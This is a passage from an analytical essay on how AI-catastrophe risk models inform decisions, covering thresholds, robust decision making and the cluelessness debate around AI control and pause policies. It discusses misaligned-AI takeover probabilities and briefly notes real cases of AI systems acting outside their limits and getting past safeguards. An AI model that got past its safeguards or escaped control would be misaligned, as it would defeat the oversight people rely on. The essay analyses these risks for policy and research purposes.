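Defenders of explicit models can accept nearly all of this, and their best reply is that critics found the errors because the models were explicit. titotal could show that the starting horizon hardly mattered because Lifland and Jurkovic had published their equations and code. Readers could object to Bates's geometric mean because Bates described the method and shared the spreadsheet. A person who had said "1.6%" or "2027" from overall judgement might have made the same mistakes, but nobody could have raised similar objections.

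Price also answers the complaint about inputs. He thinks AI experts differ only in degree from the shuttle engineers. The comparison is fair for some inputs, since engineers who have tested many AI systems can say something useful about how often testing misses a flaw. It is much less fair for the chance that a misaligned system goes on to disempower everyone, because no one has seen anything like that happen.

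The reply is also limited because readers can only catch errors that show up in the equations or the data. They found that a curve went to infinity, but they have no way to tell whether Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth premise should be 4% or 90%. A reader who would dismiss "5%" in conversation may also take it more seriously at the end of a long report.

So the models have been better at showing where people disagree than at settling the disagreement. Soares and others could give their own probabilities for the six premises in Carlsmith's chain and see where they differed. The disclosure-law example worked the same way, but it was about what a law would change, which most of these models don't cover. Carlsmith says explicitly that he isn't assessing measures to lower the risk. Barrett and Baum include such measures but don't estimate how much they would lower it.

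Governments have begun to ask for risk models anyway. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced systems to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but doesn't define the term. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a September report that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, finds no consensus on what the state of the art is. Andrew Lohn, who proposed the measures of Belief and Plausibility, co-wrote it.

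Jackson and colleagues explain why reactor methods transfer badly to language models. A fault tree works when engineers can list the ways a system might fail. Language models do many different jobs in open-ended settings, and their mistakes can look like correct answers. They describe one adaptation in which assessors trace how a system's abilities could lead to harm, write down their assumptions, and report bands of risk instead of single probabilities.

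The report also compares two fuller proposals. One builds scenarios, such as a criminal group using AI to attack a power company, and estimates how likely and how harmful each step is. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each variable's probability depends on its causes, to set the level of risk at which a company must stop. Both still need experts to supply many of the numbers. The report's open questions include how to get those numbers, how to check a finished model and who should be responsible for it. The report covers only attacks with cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and some cases of losing control of AI.

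Models of cyberattacks are easier to check than models of loss of control, because cyberattacks happen every day and researchers can compare at least some of a model's steps with what attackers manage to do. Recent cases of AI systems acting outside their limits could inform the early steps of a loss-of-control model, such as how often a system gets past its safeguards, but they can't supply the probability that people would fail to regain control of a much more capable system.

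## Choosing what to do without a precise probability

A legislator can't wait until someone finds out whether the probability of Carlsmith's fifth premise should be 4% or 90%, but often she would vote the same way in either case. Aryeh Englander of the MTAIR project therefore recommends starting with the decision. In his view, p(doom) matters only as far as it affects particular choices. A decision-maker should first work out, at least roughly, the level of risk at which her choice would change. She should then use models, data and expert judgement to find a plausible range for the risk, and stop there if the whole range lies on one side of that level.

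### Thresholds

Suppose a measure sacrifices 0.5% of the value at stake and cuts the risk of losing that value by a tenth. If the risk is p, the measure saves an expected 0.1 × p of the value, so it is worth taking when p is above 5%. Someone whose range for p is 10% to 60% should support it and doesn't need to narrow the range first. Someone whose range is 1% to 30% can't decide yet. In general, the threshold is the fraction sacrificed divided by the proportional cut in risk.

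On Englander's approach, an undecided person next asks whether more analysis is worth the money. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 20%. Her average is 11%, so she would adopt the measure. If a study showed that the risk was 2%, she would drop the measure and avoid a net loss of 0.3% of what is at stake. She expects that result half the time, so she should pay up to 0.15% of the stakes for a study that settles the question.

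Few people have said where their thresholds are. *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether decision-makers need to know only which side of a threshold the risk is on, its order of magnitude, or something more precise. The person asking guessed that the answer depends on who is deciding what, but couldn't give concrete examples. Supporters of a law could easily give one by stating the level of risk below which they would stop supporting it.

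Cheap measures can be worth taking even when the risk is low. If a research programme costs 0.002% of what is at stake and cuts the risk by 2%, it is worth funding at any risk above 0.1%, a threshold that even the superforecasters' 0.38% exceeds. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes a similar argument, which requires a person to accept only that the risk from artificial superintelligence is not negligible. This argument works well for research but doesn't extend to a measure that costs a thousand times as much and is no more effective, since its threshold would be 100%.

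Two people can also agree on the risk and on a measure's effect but have different thresholds because they disagree about what is at stake. For example, one might count only people alive today, while the other also counts future generations and so thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad. If a law's cost is 0.5% of the stakes by the first person's count, it is 0.05% by the second's, so their thresholds are 5% and 0.5%.

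The useful threshold for a pause in AI development is based on how much the pause would reduce risk, not on how high the risk is. One participant in a forum discussion argued that people who care mostly about the far future should want a pause to continue until another year of it would lower p(doom) by no more than the risk humanity faces from other sources that year. He estimated that risk from other sources at between 0.01% and 0.1%. Someone who thinks the total risk is 5% and someone who thinks it is 50% could both use his test, but both would need to know how much a year of delay would lower p(doom).

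All these calculations assume that the measure lowers the risk. If it might cut the risk by a tenth or raise it by a twentieth, knowing p isn't enough to decide whether to adopt it, because a higher p makes both the possible benefit and the possible harm larger. Uncertainty about the size of the benefit is a smaller problem. If the cut could be anywhere from 2% to 20%, the threshold could be anywhere from 25% to 2.5%, and the person whose range was 10% to 60% can no longer be sure that p is above it.

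### Doing acceptably across many models

When planners can't agree on probabilities, they can look for an option that does acceptably whichever model is right. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described one way to do this, called *robust decision making*, in a 2003 book. Planners test each option in many models, find the conditions in which it fails, change it to cope with them, and test it again. The American government used the method in a 2012 study of the Colorado River's water supply, for which nobody had trustworthy probabilities of future rainfall. Robust decision making belongs to a family of methods called decision making under deep uncertainty, which Englander lists among the tools for setting thresholds.

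The disclosure law from the earlier section illustrates the method. Its supporters and opponents disagreed about b, the amount by which hurrying raises the chance of a dangerous flaw. The table gives the risk of catastrophe for three values of b, using the same invented figures. The *regret* of an option is how much worse it does than the best option in the same row.

| Increase in the chance of a flaw (b) | No law | Publication law | Confidential reporting |
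|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 8.0% | 8.6% |
| 0.04 | 10.0% | 9.6% | 8.6% |
| 0.08 | 10.0% | 11.2% | 8.6% |
| Largest regret | 2.0 points | 2.6 points | 0.6 points |

A legislator who wants to keep her largest regret small will choose confidential reporting, and so will one who wants the risk below 9% in every row. Neither needs to assign b a probability. But a legislator who was fairly sure that b was zero would lose 0.6 points by choosing confidential reporting.

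The answer also depends on which models she includes. Suppose a critic adds one in which regulators take a lack of reports as proof of safety, so that confidential reporting raises the chance of missing a flaw from 0.5 to 0.55. The risk under the scheme is then 11%, which is higher than with no law. She can respond by changing the scheme, for instance by requiring regulators to inspect companies that report nothing, but only because someone thought of the problem.

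### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni argues that, for some purposes, the problems nobody has thought of are serious enough to defeat every comparison. His argument concerns *impartial altruists*, people who want to do the most good for everyone, counting all beings equally wherever and whenever they live. He summarises it in DiGiovanni (2026), *Cluelessness*, in three premises:

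1. *Normative.* To be justified in preferring one action to another because of its total consequences, a person must have grounds to "expect" that an idealised version of herself, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. It isn't enough that the action seems good by a rule of thumb.
2. *Conceptual.* If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no grounds to expect that the idealised self would rank the first action higher, lower or equal. The two are then *incomparable*.
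3. *Empirical.* Everybody's understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is that coarse.

He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on the ground of its total consequences.

Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they aren't equally good either. A small improvement to one option can show whether they are equal or incomparable. If a woman thinks a job in a laboratory and a job in a ministry are exactly equal, an extra £50 a year from the laboratory should decide the matter. If the £50 leaves her as undecided as before, she didn't think the jobs were equal. DiGiovanni's example is the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training powerful AI systems, which gathered nearly 34,000 signatures. Someone who has no idea whether a pause would raise or lower existential risk might give the signatures a little weight. DiGiovanni thinks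 that if the number rose to 40,000, they should still have no idea.

Imprecise credences, which are sets of probability functions, fit this pattern. Suppose the value of a pause, relative to no pause, runs from −10 to +8 across her set. Improving the pause by 0.1 moves the range to between −9.9 and +8.1, and the functions still disagree about whether pausing is better. Under the *maximality rule*, one action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every function in the set. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) had already argued that the priorities many effective altruists recommend are hard to reconcile with this rule.

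To support the empirical premise, DiGiovanni works through research on *AI control*, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. He supposes that somebody's values will soon become permanent, and asks how the research changes the chance of each outcome. The table shows two of his cases, on a scale where higher numbers mean a better future. He takes the numbers from ranges that he calls wild guesses.

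| Who ends up in control | Change in probability | Value, case 1 | Value, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | −2.0 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans | +1.0 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anyone or anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| Total effect of the research | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

In both cases the research cuts the chance of a misaligned takeover by two percentage points, as its funders hoped. It makes the future worse in case 2 because benevolent humans build a worse world than the AI would have. DiGiovanni suggests that humans might reflect less carefully than the AI before permanently fixing their values. He also doubts that the research would reliably have the intended effect, since it might speed up AI progress or make companies complacent. He therefore lets its effect on the chance of a misaligned takeover range from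 a fall of two points to a rise of one.

Many readers will find Case 2 perverse, and they have a point if they care mainly about people alive now, who would do badly under a misaligned AI whatever it went on to build. The argument is therefore much weaker for a legislator who answers to her constituents than for a philanthropist trying to improve the whole future of the universe.

In September 2026 DiGiovanni clarified that he thinks the considerations people have missed, or have grasped only vaguely, weigh heavily on both sides, and that it is unclear which side they favour. He does not claim that the mere possibility of an unknown objection cancels a known benefit. He doesn't require anyone to *know* what their idealised self would choose, and he accepts that a comparison can be justified without a formal model. He also accepts that there are impartial reasons for particular safety measures,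 but denies that the balance of reasons favours them. He thinks judging the far future differs from judging everyday matters only in degree. He doesn't recommend doing nothing, because doing nothing is also incomparable with the alternatives.

He also thinks people discover considerations in a biased way, noticing the ones that interest them or their friends. A campaigner for AI welfare might learn, for example, that public sympathy could help a misaligned AI take over. That should change her view of what else she has missed, but it's hard to say by how much.

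His other evidence is a history of surprises that reversed people's judgements. In Tremlett and DiGiovanni (2026), *AMA*, an online question session, Ben West asked for the clearest example. DiGiovanni suggested campaigns against eating beef, which can backfire the same way as the pig campaign described earlier. West answered that he had come across that worry years ago, perhaps in a 2007 post, and that effective altruists now mostly discuss more precise versions of what they discussed in 2016. To him this looked like new evidence about known possibilities, not the discovery of new ones. DiGiovanni replied that people had known of such dangers only vaguely, and gave them too little weight because they hadn't seen the specific causes.

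Both descriptions fit the cases. West's is more hopeful, because a person who has named a danger can at least start to estimate it. But ten years is a short record for judging claims about the far future. A participant in the same discussion pointed out that the Chinese alchemists who discovered gunpowder were looking for an elixir of life and could hardly have imagined modern war.

### Flipping a coin between two gambles

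The Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for replies to DiGiovanni and published selected entries during its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) in August. The competition received 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The judges, Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni, awarded three prizes but withheld an extra one of up to $50,000 because no essay had changed their minds significantly. All three judges had written in support of cluelessness or worked on theories that start from it, so their verdict is weak evidence of how a neutral reader would judge the replies.

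The winning paper, Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026), describes a person so clueless about a claim X that her probabilities for it run from below 1% to above 99%. She can save 100 lives if X is true, save 100 lives if X is false, or save one life for certain. Neither gamble saves more lives on average than the certain option on every probability function in her set. If X has a probability of 0.5%, for example, the first gamble saves only half a life on average.

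Now let her toss a fair coin, betting on X if it lands heads and against X if it lands tails. If p is the probability of X, she saves on average

0.5 × 100p + 0.5 × 100(1 − p) = 50 lives,

whatever p is. The coin toss beats saving one life on every function, so she is justified in preferring it, and DiGiovanni's conclusion that nobody can ever justify such a preference is false.

Under suitable technical conditions, the result extends to any action that is not best on any function in the set, since some random mixture of the other actions always beats it. Thornley concludes that it is wrong to choose such an action but permissible to choose one that is uniquely best on at least one function. A person can find a permissible action by asking what she would do if she had to state a single probability.

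Thornley first proposed a simple test for which actions to avoid. It seems absurd that reflection could show a $5 donation to a charity to be better than both a $4.99 and a $5.01 donation, so he concluded that the $5 donation is never the best. But a commenter pointed out that the three donations might be equally good, in which case the $5 donation is no worse than the other two. Thornley conceded that the test doesn't rule out actions, and instead asked directly whether reflection could show an action to be best or joint best, a test he called much harder to apply.

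Clifton liked the argument but doubted that being best on one function is a strong reason to choose an action. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company could be the best choice on one function and terrible on another, on which leaving to campaign for a pause is better. He also disliked the idea of someone preferring to toss a coin when she knows that, once it lands, she will no longer prefer the action it picked to the alternative.

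The coin toss works in Thornley's example because a losing gamble does no harm. If each gamble instead caused 100 deaths when it lost, the toss would save no lives on average, and saving one life for certain would be better. The example therefore applies to the foundation discussed earlier, which could fund both the project for rapid AI progress and the one for slow progress, but not to a choice between racing and pausing when each might cause the disaster that the other would prevent.

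### Preferring something to a degree

Vinding (2026), *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, argues against the maximality rule using a case in which a group of beings will otherwise be tortured for life. An action's expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Under maximality, this action is incomparable with doing nothing, but a tiny piece of evidence that rules out the added nanosecond makes it clearly better. Vinding finds it implausible that such a small change should matter so much when all the other evidence for the action counted for nothing.

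He would let a preference come in degrees. If the expected value of an action, compared with doing nothing, runs from a negative low to a positive high, one simple measure is

degree of betterness = (high + low) ÷ (high − low).

A range from −1 to +99 gives a degree of betterness of 0.98, a range from −50 to +50 gives 0, and a range entirely above zero counts as 1. Suppose a project does 10 units of good in the near term and has long-term effects anywhere from −1,000 to +1,000. Its total effect ranges from −990 to +1,010, so its degree of betterness is 0.01. The long-term uncertainty leaves only a weak case for the project but doesn't eliminate it.

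Vinding offers this only as an illustration, and says that it can't rank several actions, since a tiny certain benefit would outrank an enormous and nearly certain one. His extended version compares the midpoints of two ranges. Clifton objected that adding the same background consequences to both actions could reverse the ranking, and Vinding himself gave an example. Four probability functions give action A the values 1, −1, −1 and −1, and action B the values 0, 0, 0 and −2. A has the higher midpoint, 0 against −1. Adding a background of −1, −1, 1 and 1 to both reverses the midpoints, although the difference between A and B on each function stays the same. Vinding isn't sure that this is a defect, but it would be hard to justify funding A and then switching to B because of something that neither affects.

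DiGiovanni worries more broadly that a person may be unable to tell even whether the degree of betterness is positive. After accounting for unawareness, he sees no reason to think that the top of a range lies further from zero than the bottom.

Vinding recommends doing research to improve estimates of what helps, and building up money and capable people to act on the results. He argues that past surprises have overturned specific large projects more often than general preparation. DiGiovanni replies that preparation also has large side effects, including on whose values become permanent. Vinding answers that side effects weaken the case for preparation but don't defeat it. Whether they only weaken it depends on his graded view, so the exchange returns to the disagreement about maximality.

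### Leaving out the people whose fate is unclear

A different approach is to set aside the effects about which a person is clueless. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, including DiGiovanni, call this *bracketing* in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025). In the *bottom-up* form, the person considers each individual whom her choice might affect, leaves out everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. If she is choosing between a malaria charity and one that grants wishes to sick children, she can see that the malaria charity would greatly benefit some children. Its effects on people born centuries from now are unclear, so she leaves those people out and gives to the malaria charity.

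In the *top-down* form, she looks for the largest groups of people for whom the combined effect is clear and does what is best for them. Kollin and colleagues rejected the bottom-up form. *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, which shared second prize, defends it by arguing that altruistic reasons come from individuals. If one person has a complaint against an action and nobody has a clear complaint against the alternative, the author sees no reason to let a total across everyone override that person's complaint.

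One judge answered that the verdict can depend on how a person identifies the individuals. If "Twiggy" is a name for whoever would be well off under option B, then option A is guaranteed to be worse for Twiggy, and anyone can invent such names. Another judge doubted that the method gives clear advice in practice, since a donation to a malaria charity is good for some people in the far future and bad for others. The author, who writes as Impartial Partially, accepts that the actual world may contain enough such people to leave a choice unsettled. Both forms of bracketing can also rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, though Kollin and colleagues think a person with such rankings can avoid a series of trades that would leave them worse off.

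Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours near-term causes over attempts to shape the far future. It may or may not favour AI safety work. People alive today would be better off if no AI catastrophe killed them, so bracketing supports measures that clearly lower that risk. If a measure's effect on the risk is unclear, bracketing leaves out people alive today too, and so doesn't support the measure.

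### Acting on a best guess

Michael Dickens, another entrant, thinks impartial altruists should act as if they had exact probabilities even when they don't write them down. His main argument is that unawareness affects everyone. DiGiovanni says a person can rule out that her sandwich will kill her because she understands the mechanisms and has eaten many sandwiches. Dickens answers that her understanding of the mechanisms doesn't cover what she is unaware of, and that she has never eaten this sandwich before. If some extrapolation from past cases is acceptable for sandwiches and geopolitical forecasts, he sees no point at which it stops being acceptable.

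He adds that people can have good reasons they can't state. Mathematicians often judge correctly that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it. But mathematicians eventually learn from proofs how good their hunches were, whereas nobody gets such feedback about the far future.

Dickens also thinks unknown considerations cancel out on average. He imagines a friend who has two hidden piles of objects and asks which is heavier. He would say they are equal in expectation, though surely not in fact. If she then drew a pebble at random from the left pile, he would lean slightly towards the left pile still being heavier, since a randomly drawn object more probably comes from the heavier pile. A commenter pointed out that a random draw is much better evidence than anything Dickens had before, so it would outweigh conflicting hints even if they didn't cancel. A fairer test would be a breeze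 that blows a little dust from one pile to the other, because someone who thinks the dust should decide which pile to bet on does believe that the hints cancel exactly.

In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni argues that forecasters' success in geopolitics doesn't settle how precise their credences should be, especially in new domains. He grants that maximality permits a very wide range of actions, but attributes this to the enormous scope of impartial altruism rather than to the rule. Dickens's argument is stronger for choices about sandwiches, where any sensible way of filling the gaps gives the same answer, but DiGiovanni's is stronger when two careful people fill them differently and disagree about whether an action is net positive, as happened with publishing interpretability research.

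### Simulated agents

dan.pandori (2026), in *The Learning Trap*, tested some of these policies in a computer simulation. The AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the entire essay and its code. The person who submitted it said so, chose the line of argument, and reproduced the results.

In the first model, an agent chooses 500 times between ten projects of unknown value, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth zero. Each time it picks a project, it gets a noisy signal of its value. An agent with precise probabilities earned about 661 on average over 300 runs. An agent with imprecise probabilities that chose at random among the options it couldn't rule out earned about 670, which is no real difference. A third agent had the same imprecise probabilities but took the safe option unless a project was better on every one of its probability functions. It never tried a project, so it learned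 nothing and earned zero.

The second model removes the feedback. An agent chooses once between two actions with equal and opposite values and never sees the result. An agent that followed its best guess did no better than one that tossed a coin. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about such cases.

In the third model, an agent can stay in a familiar area, earning 1 per step, or try an unfamiliar one. Trying it once reveals whether the new area is good, paying 2 per step from then on, or bad, costing 50 once before the agent returns home. If the agent has T steps, trying is worthwhile when the chance p that the area is good exceeds

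51 ÷ (T + 51).

This is 0.34 for 100 steps and 0.09 for 500. An agent whose probabilities for p run from 0.15 to 0.9 therefore can't decide with 100 steps, but with 500 steps it should explore, because every probability function in its set favours exploring. The essay concludes that policies of exploring and adapting can be comparable even when single actions aren't.

DiGiovanni replied that he had never told anyone to default to the safe option. He added that learning *some* new considerations isn't enough, because a person needs the ones that determine the sign. He also said that nobody knows how many steps humanity has left.

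The result also depends on the loss from a bad area being 50. If a bad area instead ended the game at once, an explorer would earn 2T with probability p and nothing otherwise, while staying at home would earn T. She should then explore only if p is above 0.5, however long the horizon. The essay's result is therefore encouraging for trials that people can survive and learn from, such as a pilot reporting scheme, but gives no support to trying out an AI system that may be uncontrollable.

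### Choosing between AI safety measures today

Suppose a foundation can pay for a pilot of confidential accident reporting, fund research on how well safety measures work, back a campaign for a treaty to halt advanced AI, or keep its money for later.

If its directors use thresholds, they will probably fund the pilot, which is cheap, and will want an estimate of how much the campaign would reduce the risk before they consider funding the campaign. If they use robust decision making, they would list ways the pilot could fail, choose a fix for each, and decide in advance what would make them end it. Both approaches need someone to judge whether each measure raises or lowers the risk.

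Acting on a best guess could lead to any of the four options. A director with a p(doom) of 90% who trusts governments to enforce a treaty would back the campaign. Thornley's rule also allows this, because the campaign is best on at least one probability function she takes seriously, but it would let a colleague fund something else. Vinding would favour the research and the savings. A director who uses bracketing would ask which identifiable people each project helps. The pilot does well by that standard if it prevents ordinary AI accidents in hospitals and power grids, whatever its effect on extinction risk.

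DiGiovanni's advice depends on how much of his argument the directors accept. If they accept his first two premises but think the third doesn't apply to cautious steps such as saving money, he says they should take those steps and drop projects that rely on arbitrary guesses. If they accept all three, total welfare gives them no reason to choose one project over another. They can still choose for other reasons, such as promises to their donors or a duty to people near them.

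These views differ most on the campaign, because its effects are large and hard to reverse, and people disagree about whether they would be good or bad. They differ less on the pilot, because it costs little and because the directors could see within two years how many companies had filed reports and whether testing had fallen.
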